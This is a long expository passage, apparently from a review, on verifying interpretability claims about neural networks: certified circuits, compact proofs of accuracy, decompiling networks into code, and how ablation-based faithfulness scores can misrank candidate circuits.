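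To check whether a neural circuit meets the definition, Hadad and colleagues combine a copy of the circuit with the whole network so that both receive the same input. This is the hardware engineers' miter again, except that it takes differences between output scores instead of XORing bits. They then use a *neural network verifier*, a program that proves facts about a network's outputs over a region of inputs, to try to prove that the difference never exceeds $\delta$.

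The proof works because G and C receive the same x, so when one output rises, the other does too. For x from 0 to 1, G(x) and C(x) each lie between 0 and 1, but those ranges alone show only that their difference lies between −1 and 1.

For networks built from ReLUs and similar components, a verifier can in principle settle the question exactly. To save time, verifiers often calculate limits guaranteed to contain the outputs instead. If these limits are too wide, the verifier can fail to prove a true claim.

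### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues compared two ways of finding neural circuits in small image networks. Both start with the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each one if the rest still match the original network closely enough. The sampling version checks the match on a set of images, and the verified version proves it for every input in a region around those images.

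The experiments used four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for MNIST and *convolutional filters* (groups of weights that detect a pattern across an image) for the other three. Each figure is an average over 100 batches of images, with one neural circuit per batch.

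| Dataset | Size, sampled | Held over the region, sampled | Size, verified | Search time, sampled | Search time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the verified neural circuits held over the region because the method accepts only removals it can prove safe. The more informative result is that, on the runway images, more than nine in ten of the sampled circuits did not keep their match across small changes to the images. Fixing this took between 2% and 26% more components, so the guarantee adds little to a circuit's size, but it takes much more time to obtain.

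The guarantee is also local, because each neural circuit's certificate covers only small regions around the images in one batch. A claim about how the network recognises the digit 7 would have to cover every 7 that people might write, and those images extend far beyond these regions.

The certificate's guarantee also depends on the tolerance $\delta$. If no output score can change by more than $\delta$, the gap between two scores can change by at most 2$\delta$, so the neural circuit is certain to choose the same answer only where the network's top score exceeds every other score by more than 2$\delta$.

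### Covering a range of replacement signals

The first definition fixes the signals outside the neural circuit at a single set of values. A circuit could match the network when those signals are zero but not when they are slightly different, so the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of values.

Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee. They keep the input to the neural circuit at one of the chosen images, $x_j$, and let the outside signals take any values that the network itself produces on some image $z$ in a region $Z$:

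$$\forall \alpha \in \mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(Z):\quad \lVert f_C(x_j \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x_j) \rVert \le \delta$$

The set $\mathcal{H}_{\bar{C}}(Z)$ contains all these combinations of signals. Ordinary resampling tries a few of them, and this proof covers them all.

The two networks no longer share an input here. The whole network processes $z$, while the neural circuit processes $x_j$ and receives the signals that the rest of the network produces on $z$. The verifier searches for a $z$ whose signals push the circuit's answer too far from the whole network's normal answer to $x_j$.

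Neural circuits found with zero ablation met this guarantee in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with mean ablation in 33% to 63%. The verified search again produced neural circuits of similar size and took 3 to 90 minutes on average. One query can also prove that both guarantees hold when the input and the outside signals vary at the same time.

### Grades of minimality

The whole network always matches itself, so a guarantee of equivalence is more useful if the neural circuit is also small. "Minimal" can mean several things, which Hadad and colleagues illustrate with a toy network. It has two inputs, a and b, and XORs the outputs of six components:

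| v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | a | a XOR b | a XOR b | 0 |

The repeated values cancel, so the network's output is b. Each of the following neural circuits also outputs b on every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks the match | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
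| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No matching neural circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The three-component example is only locally minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together would preserve the match. A search that removes components one at a time can stop at such a circuit. Hadad and colleagues proved that this can't happen if adding components never spoils a match. They also gave conditions under which proving both of their guarantees together ensures that adding components never does.

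Proving that a neural circuit is subset-minimal doesn't prove that it is the only such circuit. For example, component v1 passes b through unchanged, while v2 and v4 together obtain b by cancelling a. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither contains an unnecessary part.

### What the certificate leaves open

These proofs compare only numbers, so they can't confirm that a label such as "red border" is right for a filter in a traffic-sign network. They also don't rule out a hidden trigger outside the certified region, such as a particular sticker on a sign.

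In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply bounded equivalence to individual layers of language models. Researchers often explain a layer by training a substitute that imitates it using many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. They then label the features and treat the labels as an account of the layer. Ladner and Althoff ask how much the substitute's output can differ from the layer's when someone rephrases a sentence. They call a substitute $\delta$-equivalent over a region of inputs if none of its output values there differs from the layer's by more than $\delta$.

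For GPT-2, the proven $\delta$ was below 1 for one kind of substitute at layer 1. This bound isn't very tight, because rephrasing a sentence changed the model's own activations by similar amounts. The bounds were larger at later layers, and looseness in the verifier doesn't fully explain this, since a direct search for bad inputs also found larger differences there. Training the layer-6 substitute with the verification goal in mind lowered the provable bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest across the region.

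Proofs for separate layers cover the whole model only if everything one layer can produce falls within the region certified for the next. Ladner and Althoff's proofs don't yet meet this condition. They built each layer's region from sampled activations, and the region for layer 6 would need to be about five times larger.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A different approach starts with a theorem about the network's accuracy and asks how much an explanation helps to prove it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced the method. The theorem has the form

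$$\frac{\text{inputs the network gets right}}{\text{all possible inputs}} \ge b$$

Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is long and requires no understanding. The bound b = 0 holds for every network and takes no work to prove. A good explanation should allow a proof much shorter than brute force that still gives a b close to the true accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

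The proof uses the explanation to simplify the network, then assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values, which Gross and colleagues call a *pessimal ablation*. The theorem therefore holds even if the explanation is false, so the explanation isn't part of the trusted base. A false explanation leaves a lot out, which makes b low.

This combines correctness and compression, two requirements that hardware engineers check separately. A copy of the network's weights would earn no credit as an explanation because it would give no shortcut.

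### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP layers. On average, the transformers got 99.92% of inputs right.

In the proposed mechanism, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 9, 11, the head would give 71% of its attention to 12, 21% to 11, 6% to 10 and 2% to 9, and 12 would get the highest output score.

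A brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. To show that the network gives the right answer for 9, 40, 23, 12, it's enough to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and one of the others, such as 40, 12 and 23. That leaves at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of numbers to consider.

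Even shorter proofs avoid going through all these triples by relying on the more detailed claim that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Three numbers at a time | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Full explanation, best variant | 70.2% | about 2 million |
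| Same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force. The drop to 70.2% means that the explanation, with this style of proof, can't account for the remaining correct answers, not that the networks are less accurate than they seem.

Explanations that fit better tended to give better bounds. Among the shortest proofs, b was generally higher for networks whose attention followed the simple size pattern more closely. But the skill of the person writing the proof also matters, as the last two rows show. In another pair of proofs, both of which simplified a minor part of the network, one method for bounding the leftover error gave 63.3% and the other gave 0.0003%.

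A theorem about accuracy can also support only limited claims, because the explanation doesn't have to predict the network's mistakes. Those mistakes only lower the accuracy that the proof has to account for. For neural circuits in GPT-2 Small, checking whether the circuit made the same errors as the full model was the more revealing test.

### How unexplained errors accumulate

The size pattern fits the head's attention scores very well. In a standard decomposition of the scores into separate patterns, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next. The scores come from multiplying several matrices, and simplifying each matrix separately would shorten the proof. But each simplification leaves a small error, and a proof that doesn't account for how these errors combine has to assume that they all reinforce one another. Gross and colleagues found that the resulting bound was orders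 of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

The problem is worse in networks with many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for it:

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

Here $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $e_l$ is the new error added at that layer, and $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can double earlier errors, the largest possible error after ten layers is 10.23, about a thousand times the error each layer adds.

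In practice, small errors often partly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this. If so, an explanation could be right about everything of interest and still not lead to a short proof with a useful bound. They suggest replacing the worst case with a reasoned estimate of the typical case, which would give up the certainty of a proof.

### Later compact proofs

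The networks in that study had no blocks of neurons, which are harder to simplify than attention. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, took on such a block in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what went into the block and what came out, but had confirmed the step between only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate an integral:

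$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos\big(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\big)\big] \cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The network adds a and b, c is a possible answer, and k is one of a few frequencies it uses. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. The result is largest when c is the correct sum. This account makes it possible to bound the block's error in time proportional to its number of weights, without running it on all 3,481 input pairs.

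Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways. Wu and colleagues proposed a third account and tested it on 100 networks as follows:

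1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
3. Calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as proved correct if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

This contains a bounded equivalence proof that the real and idealised networks agree within a tolerance small enough to preserve the answer. Because the idealised network treats all pairs of reorderings alike, one run is enough for step 2. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

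The new explanation gave a guarantee of nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for about half. Many of the proofs failed because the explanation was wrong for those networks. Without these failures, the researchers would not have learned that 45 of the networks departed from the explanation in specific ways. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%.

One earlier explanation, that each neuron treats certain groups of reorderings alike, gave a bound of 0% for every network, but that isn't enough to reject it. Its observations about single neurons were correct, but they didn't specify enough about how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues add that their method of turning the explanation into a proof may have made the bound looser than necessary. They consider a tight bound strong evidence for an explanation and a useless bound only weak evidence against it. The earlier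 team's intervention experiments had the opposite weakness, since they still supported the explanation when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network it could not fit.

All these proofs took people a lot of work, because each new task needed its own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but note that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a way to automate the work with a *crosscoder*, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof treats each neuron as responding to a single dominant feature and counts the rest as error. In a small language model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total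 on average. Training the crosscoder to reduce the overlap raised this to 60%, and it still described the activations almost as accurately. The method gives a meaningful bound for a single block of neurons in that model, but not yet for the whole model.

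## Can a neural network be translated back into code?

A compact proof starts from an existing explanation, whereas a decompiler has to produce one as code that people can run and test. Researchers have tried to extract rules from trained neural networks since the late 1980s. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) contrasts training an ordinary network and then looking for rules that only approximate it with building a network whose weights encode a formula exactly. The attempts made in 2026 range from networks that began as programs to ordinary language models.

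### A network that plays Breakout

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could write the weights of a small neural network without training it. One of these networks plays a miniature version of Breakout, the arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment and then tried to turn the network back into a program (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Alan Turing Institute working note, 2026).

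Two AI models, Astra itself and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did this job separately. Each received the network's weights and layout, along with the game's rules and source code. The models could analyse the weights with Python, but were told not to run the network or any of its layers, or simulate the game. Nothing enforced these instructions, but another AI agent checked afterwards and found no breach. Opus took about six minutes and Astra about four.

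The two Python programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers compared. Over 1,000 games, they also had the same average score as the network, 502.9. If the states were independent, the 3/n rule would put the rate of disagreement below about 0.006%. States from the same game tend to be alike, so the real limit is probably higher.

Both models gave the same account of how the network plays. Two units in the first layer track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Neither model found any connection to the bricks.

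The decompilation succeeded, but the network was already a compiled program. Astra had designed a strategy and encoded it in the weights. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights are non-zero, and those are large, with a median size of 10 and a maximum of 1,000. In a network that had learned by trial and error, nearly all the weights were non-zero, with a median size of 0.08. Astra had also described its design when it wrote the network, so the researchers could check the decompiled programs against an author's account, which no trained network has.

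The two models also decompiled three more Breakout networks, written by Opus itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the older Claude Opus 4.5. The last two networks play badly, scoring 14 and 1, and the code reproduced their moves, including the mistakes, in every state tested. As with neural circuits, agreement on mistakes is stronger evidence than agreement on correct moves.

The network that Opus 5.5 wrote shows why a claim of equivalence has to state which inputs it covers. The deciding units in Astra's network have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off. The code therefore matches the network even on boards that no game could produce, such as one with two balls. Opus used weights of about 3 for the same job, and rules describe its network exactly only on boards that can occur in a game. Those rules are enough to describe how Opus's network plays, but they may be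 wrong about how it responds to an impossible board.

Astra did less well at reading trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained some on new games, including a version of Whac-A-Mole in which the player walks to a mole and whacks it by choosing the "do nothing" action. From the weights, Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In general, it recovered where things were on the board but missed most of what the actions did. The two tests aren't quite comparable, because Astra had no tools for this one.

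### Ordinary transformers with one task each

RASP is a small programming language for describing what transformers compute. A compiler called Tracr turns RASP programs into transformer weights, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) mentions a project that trained a model to recover the programs from those weights. As with Breakout, the weights had started out as a program. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) instead studies transformers produced by standard training. These were small GPT-2-style networks with one to four layers, and each had learned a single task, such as sorting a list.

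Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. Transformers contain *layer normalisation*, a step that rescales the activations at each position according to how much they vary. The method replaces this changing scale with a fixed one, and the rewriting is exact as long as this replacement doesn't change the network's behaviour.

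The exact program is no easier to understand than the weights. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. The method therefore removes lines while trying to keep the program's predictions close to the network's, and where it can, it replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "select the previous position". This left three lines, which average over the string to get each character's share, turn the shares into scores, and turn the scores into probabilities. For a smaller network trained on the same task, the method reduced a 56-line exact program to three lines equivalent to these.

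Huang and colleagues measure success by *match accuracy*:

$$M = \frac{\text{inputs with the same prediction at every scored position}}{\text{inputs tested}}$$

They accept a program if $M$ is at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The networks had trained on inputs of up to 50. This test is strict about each input. If a task has 100 output symbols and errors are independent, the program must agree with the network on about 99.9% of symbols to reach 90%. But one input in ten can still be a counterexample, and a hardware engineer would reject a recovered design for a single one.

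An accepted program can also contain a part that nobody has translated. For each number, the sorting program finds the smallest number in the list that is larger. Given 10, 15, 4, 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15. One of its lines is a learned function, and the researchers inferred from twelve sample inputs that it picks out the strongest candidate. The program's match accuracy includes the function's behavior, but the explanation of what the function does depends on those twelve samples.

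The table shows the results for the best network on each task. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets.

| Tasks | Network works on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Network fails on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were copying a string with repeated symbols, telling whether a string has an even number of 1s, and binary addition. Huang and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably doesn't contain a short program. This is plausible for addition, where the network got only half the sums right even on the shorter inputs.

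It doesn't explain why decompilation failed on five formal languages that the network handled perfectly at every length. One of these was brackets nested up to three deep, although the method succeeded for limits of two, four and twelve. In all five networks, fixing the scale of the layer normalisation changed the behaviour too much. A failed decompilation can therefore mean either that the network has no short program or that the method can't express the one it has.

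Six of the networks that the researchers had failed to decompile were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but poor on the longest ones. When the researchers compared program and network only on the shorter inputs, they could decompile three of the six. They still couldn't decompile the other three, so near-perfect behaviour on a domain doesn't guarantee a readable program for it.

Whether a network can be decompiled also depends on luck in training. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks on which the method had succeeded, Huang and colleagues retrained one network design from ten random starts. The method decompiled 56 of the 80 networks. It decompiled all ten that were trained to find the most frequent character, producing the same program each time, but only one of the ten trained to count from one number up to another.

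### Transformers built for extraction

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes extraction easier by changing the network. Its Discrete Transformer builds on the design behind the faulty counting program. It keeps each intermediate result in its own slot, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them all into one shared list of numbers. Each attention head copies a number from one position to another, and each small block of neurons usually takes two numbers and returns one. During training, soft choices about which slots to read gradually become definite.

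To extract the code, the researchers check whether each head copies from a fixed distance back or copies the largest or smallest number in a window. For each block of neurons, they record its inputs and outputs and use *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits the numbers. They then work backwards from the output, substituting these rules and formulas until only the original inputs remain.

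One network reports whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If $x$ is the current bit and $y$ the previous one, the extracted code amounts to

$$V = 3.57\,(x - 0.41)(y - 0.41) - 0.61$$

$$\text{output} = -0.56\,V + 0.17x + 0.17y$$

Multiplied out, this is roughly 0.99x + 0.99y − 2.00xy + 0.01. Zhang and colleagues simplify it to x + y − 2xy, the formula for XOR that also appears in algebraic proofs about hardware. When x and y are bits, the two formulas differ by at most 0.02, so they round to the same answer. But the short formula leaves out a detail of the mechanism, because it merges two attention heads that both fetch the previous bit in the original code.

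The extracted programs got every test answer right on 20 of the 24 whole-number tasks. The exceptions were magnetic (2% right), div_3 (67%), balanced_parenthesis (98%) and bit_addition (99%). The programs were scored against the right answers, not the network's answers, so a low score doesn't show whether the network or the extraction was at fault. The researchers had also left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express.

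Changing the architecture can change the algorithm. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally calculates y + ReLU(x − y). When Zhang and colleagues removed the blocks of neurons, an attention head learned to copy the larger number instead. A program from a Discrete Transformer is therefore weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task. The design also limits what the network can compute, since tasks that combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

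### Programs in place of attention heads

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) tries to translate only part of ordinary language models, including GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, into code. Its programs predict an attention head's pattern, which is the table of how strongly each word draws on each earlier word. The head's own weights still determine what information it moves.

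Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, received a summary of each head's strongest attention on some simple children's stories and wrote a Python function to predict the pattern from the text. The researchers scored each function by its overlap with the real pattern:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the real attention from word $i$ to word $j$, and $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the prediction. If a word divides its attention 0.7 to 0.3 between two earlier words and the program predicts that all of it goes to the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or 54%.

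For each head, Hayes and colleagues then picked the best program from the whole library. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, that program had been written for a different head. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for Llama-3B.

They also replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. Replacing 25% of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, the models did about as well as before with 30–40% of heads replaced. But each set had only 200 questions, so each score has a margin of error of up to seven percentage points.

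A bigger problem is that some of these heads may hardly matter. The researchers also deleted the same heads, in the same order, instead of replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did until about a quarter were gone. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion and replacement gave almost the same results until about half the heads in GPT-2, or a third in TinyLlama, were gone. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mostly to the first word, and Hayes and colleagues suspect that these heads contribute little.

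The paper concludes that its programs capture almost the whole role of up to 30–40% of heads. The deletion results support a weaker conclusion, because an empty program would have passed much of the question-answering test. The perplexity results are better evidence. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with the programs raised perplexity less than deleting them did at every level tested. Programs of the wrong type raised it far more, by over 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced.

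### A rule that covers every input

All these tests relied on samples of inputs. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) accept a rule only after a proof that covers every input in a declared domain. Their small, specially designed networks learn to answer questions about families and graphs, such as whether a person has a father. The networks have built-in operations for questions like "is there anyone who…?", and their values are set to +1 or −1 between steps.

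The extraction method divides all possible inputs into cases and calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. If one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 5, their sum lies between 4 and 7. The method always rounds outwards, so the interval always contains the true value. If the final interval for a case is entirely at or above zero, the network's output is yes, and if it is entirely below zero, the output is no. If the interval for any case includes values on both sides of this threshold, the method returns no rule. Otherwise, the rule is the list of cases in which the output is yes.

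For "has a father", the built-in operation searches the family for a father of person $x$. Its result $v$ is 0 if there is none and about 0.4820 if there is one, however large the family is. Two cases therefore cover every possible family. Seven hidden units then each compute

$$h = \sigma(\eta v + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

with their own weights $\eta$ and $b$. The first has $\eta$ = 27.3054 and $b$ = −0.4212, so its value is about 0.396 without a father and almost exactly 1 with one. The network combines $v$ and the seven hidden values into four numbers, $z_1$ to $z_4$, and snaps each to +1 or −1, giving $s_1$ to $s_4$. The output is

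$$\ell = 2.3206\,s_1 + 2.3226\,s_2 - 4.7865\,s_3 - 7.1275\,s_4 - 1.1646$$

| Quantity | No father | Father |
|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 7.6355 to 7.6356, so +1 | 7.7314 to 7.7315, so +1 |
| $z_2$ | 3.5970 to 3.5971, so +1 | 5.9181 to 5.9182, so +1 |
| $z_3$ | 0.0047 to 0.0048, so +1 | −8.0058 to −8.0057, so −1 |
| $z_4$ | 0.1522 to 0.1523, so +1 | −7.1232 to −7.1231, so −1 |
| $\ell$ | −8.4355 to −8.4354, so no | 15.3924 to 15.3925, so yes |

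The extracted rule is that some $y$ is the father of $x$. It holds for every family that meets the declared conditions, for example that nobody has two fathers or is their own ancestor.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Rounding matters most when a value is close to a threshold, and $z_3$ is less than 0.005 above zero when there is no father. Hara and Watanabe say that extending the proof to the network as it actually runs would require bounds on the rounding errors.

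A second proof compares the extracted rule with the rule the network was supposed to learn. Keeping the two proofs separate avoids confusing what the network does with what it was supposed to do. In one case, the intended rule for finding a route of up to six steps was to take up to four steps and then up to two. The extracted rule was equivalent but had the order reversed, so the extraction hadn't just repeated the intended rule.

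Of 140 training runs on 14 tasks, 96 passed both proofs, 18 produced a counterexample and 26 were inconclusive. Twelve of the inconclusive networks made no errors on validation or test data, yet at least two of these were wrong. Those two were supposed to determine whether a point in a graph has exactly one (or exactly two) arrows leaving it, but they also required at least one point in the graph not to be red. The test graphs had at least ten points, each with a 25% chance of being red, so fewer than one in a million would be all red. At least one of the other inconclusive networks was right, but the method failed to prove it.

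Exact translation can also produce unreadable rules. The first formula extracted for testing whether a point has a red neighbour was 355,428 characters long. Simplifications that were proved correct reduced it to one short statement.

### Designed networks and ordinary ones

The strictest results come from the networks that were easiest to read. Astra's Breakout network had a few large weights and an explicit plan, and Hara and Watanabe's networks had definite states and few connections. The standard is weaker for ordinary transformers trained on one task, which require agreement on only 90% of random inputs. It is weaker still for language models, where it is a tolerable loss of performance after replacing one part of some attention heads.

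Ordinary training is only part of the obstacle, however. Huang and colleagues' transformers had no special design, yet most of those that worked on longer inputs still reduced to short programs. Each had a single task with a rule that people could already state, which may matter as much as how the network was made. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program, its attempts averaged 50% accuracy, while a trained network of the same size reached 97%. Astra couldn't write down in advance what makes the trained network more accurate, and it is an open question whether readable code could describe it.

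Networks with a known design are useful for testing decompilation methods because researchers can check the recovered code against the design. Success on them is weak evidence that the same methods work on trained networks. The Breakout networks that Goworek and colleagues decompiled were all written by AI models. A direct comparison would give one decompiler, using the same tools, a written network and a trained network for the same game.

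## Do ablation scores pick out the right neural circuit?

The methods that turn small networks into code don't yet work on whole language models, so claims about their mechanisms usually name a neural circuit instead. The main evidence for these claims is an ablation score, which researchers also use to choose between rival neural circuits for the same behaviour. That works only if the better neural circuit gets the higher score, and experiments from October 2026 found many cases in which it didn't.

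### Keeping some parts and replacing the rest

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of the *indirect-object task*, so called because the missing word is the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 Small's answer to 26 attention heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In their account, some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others use this to reduce the attention that a last group, the *name movers*, pays to "John". The name movers then copy the name they still attend to, "Mary".

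To test this account, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside the neural circuit with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but use three different names, with none repeated. They left the blocks of neurons unchanged. The averages keep the information that a name should come next, but not which name it should be. They then measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John". This lead averaged 3.56 in the whole network, and the circuit kept 87% of it.

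Many later studies use the faithfulness score based on KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities instead of two scores. For a prompt $x$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{y} p_M(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_M(y \mid x)}{p_{S,a}(y \mid x)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next words. For each word, the formula compares the whole network's probability, $p_M$, with the neural circuit's, $p_{S,a}$, by taking the logarithm of their ratio. Words that the network considers likely count for more. The score is minus the average divergence, so higher is better.

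The type of replacement used in an ablation can change what the remaining components do. Suppose a neuron in the circuit turns on when its total input exceeds 12. It receives 3 from another part of the circuit and 10 from an outside component that outputs 10 on every prompt. The total of 13 normally turns it on. Zero ablation of the outside component reduces the total to 3 and turns the neuron off, even though that component carried no information about the prompt. Replacing the component's output with an average or resampled value would still supply 10, so the neuron would stay on.

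If the outside component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 20 on the other half, replacing its output with the average gives the neuron 10, a value it never receives in the intact network. Resampling supplies 0 or 20, both normal values, but it may supply the wrong one for this prompt.

### One neural circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers have to choose the type of replacement, whether to replace a component's whole output or only the signals on particular connections, and whether to do so at every word or only some.

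These decisions greatly affected the score for Wang and colleagues' neural circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and replacing signals at every word also lowered them. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the neural circuit favoured the wrong name. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the neural circuit favours the right name more strongly than the network does, so it is not better than a perfect score.

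Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. Suppose the network's leads for the right name are 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the neural circuit's leads are 3 and 0.3. Adding up the leads before dividing gives 3.3 out of 4.1, or 80%. Dividing first and then averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 188%.

Discovery algorithms often select particular connections, but many evaluations then keep every outgoing connection of the selected components. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this can also inflate results. On a task that involved copying a word from earlier in the text, it raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

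Even a network with a known mechanism may not settle which replacement is right. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a program that reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this signal with an identical one, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the signal and makes the connection seem essential. Three discovery algorithms based on resampling had appeared to make mistakes on this network only because the answer key was based on zeros. With a key based on resampling, all three recovered the neural circuit perfectly.

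The compiled program was known here, and the only question was which connections to count as part of the neural circuit. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. For the sentence about Mary and John, they recommend zeros if a researcher wants to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name, and averages if the researcher only wants to know how the network picks the right name. Partly for this reason, *CircuitKIT* reports scores under several replacements instead of one.

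### When the worse candidate scores higher

A score that varies with the method could still be useful if it ranked neural circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of candidate circuits of equal size. They computed each candidate's faithfulness on 100 prompts. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often its answer matched the whole network's, each time using signals resampled from three other prompts. They counted a pair as *misranked* if the candidate with the higher faithfulness matched the network less often.

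In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues started from neural circuits that earlier researchers had published. They made candidate circuits by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of them, without using a discovery algorithm. The four tasks were the indirect-object task, Greater-Than (choosing a year ending later than the one given), completing a Python function's documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym.

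| Task | Misranked, resampling | Misranked, averages | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, the score based on zeros was no better than chance, which would misrank about half the pairs. In the pairs that the score misranked, the candidate with the higher score did 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

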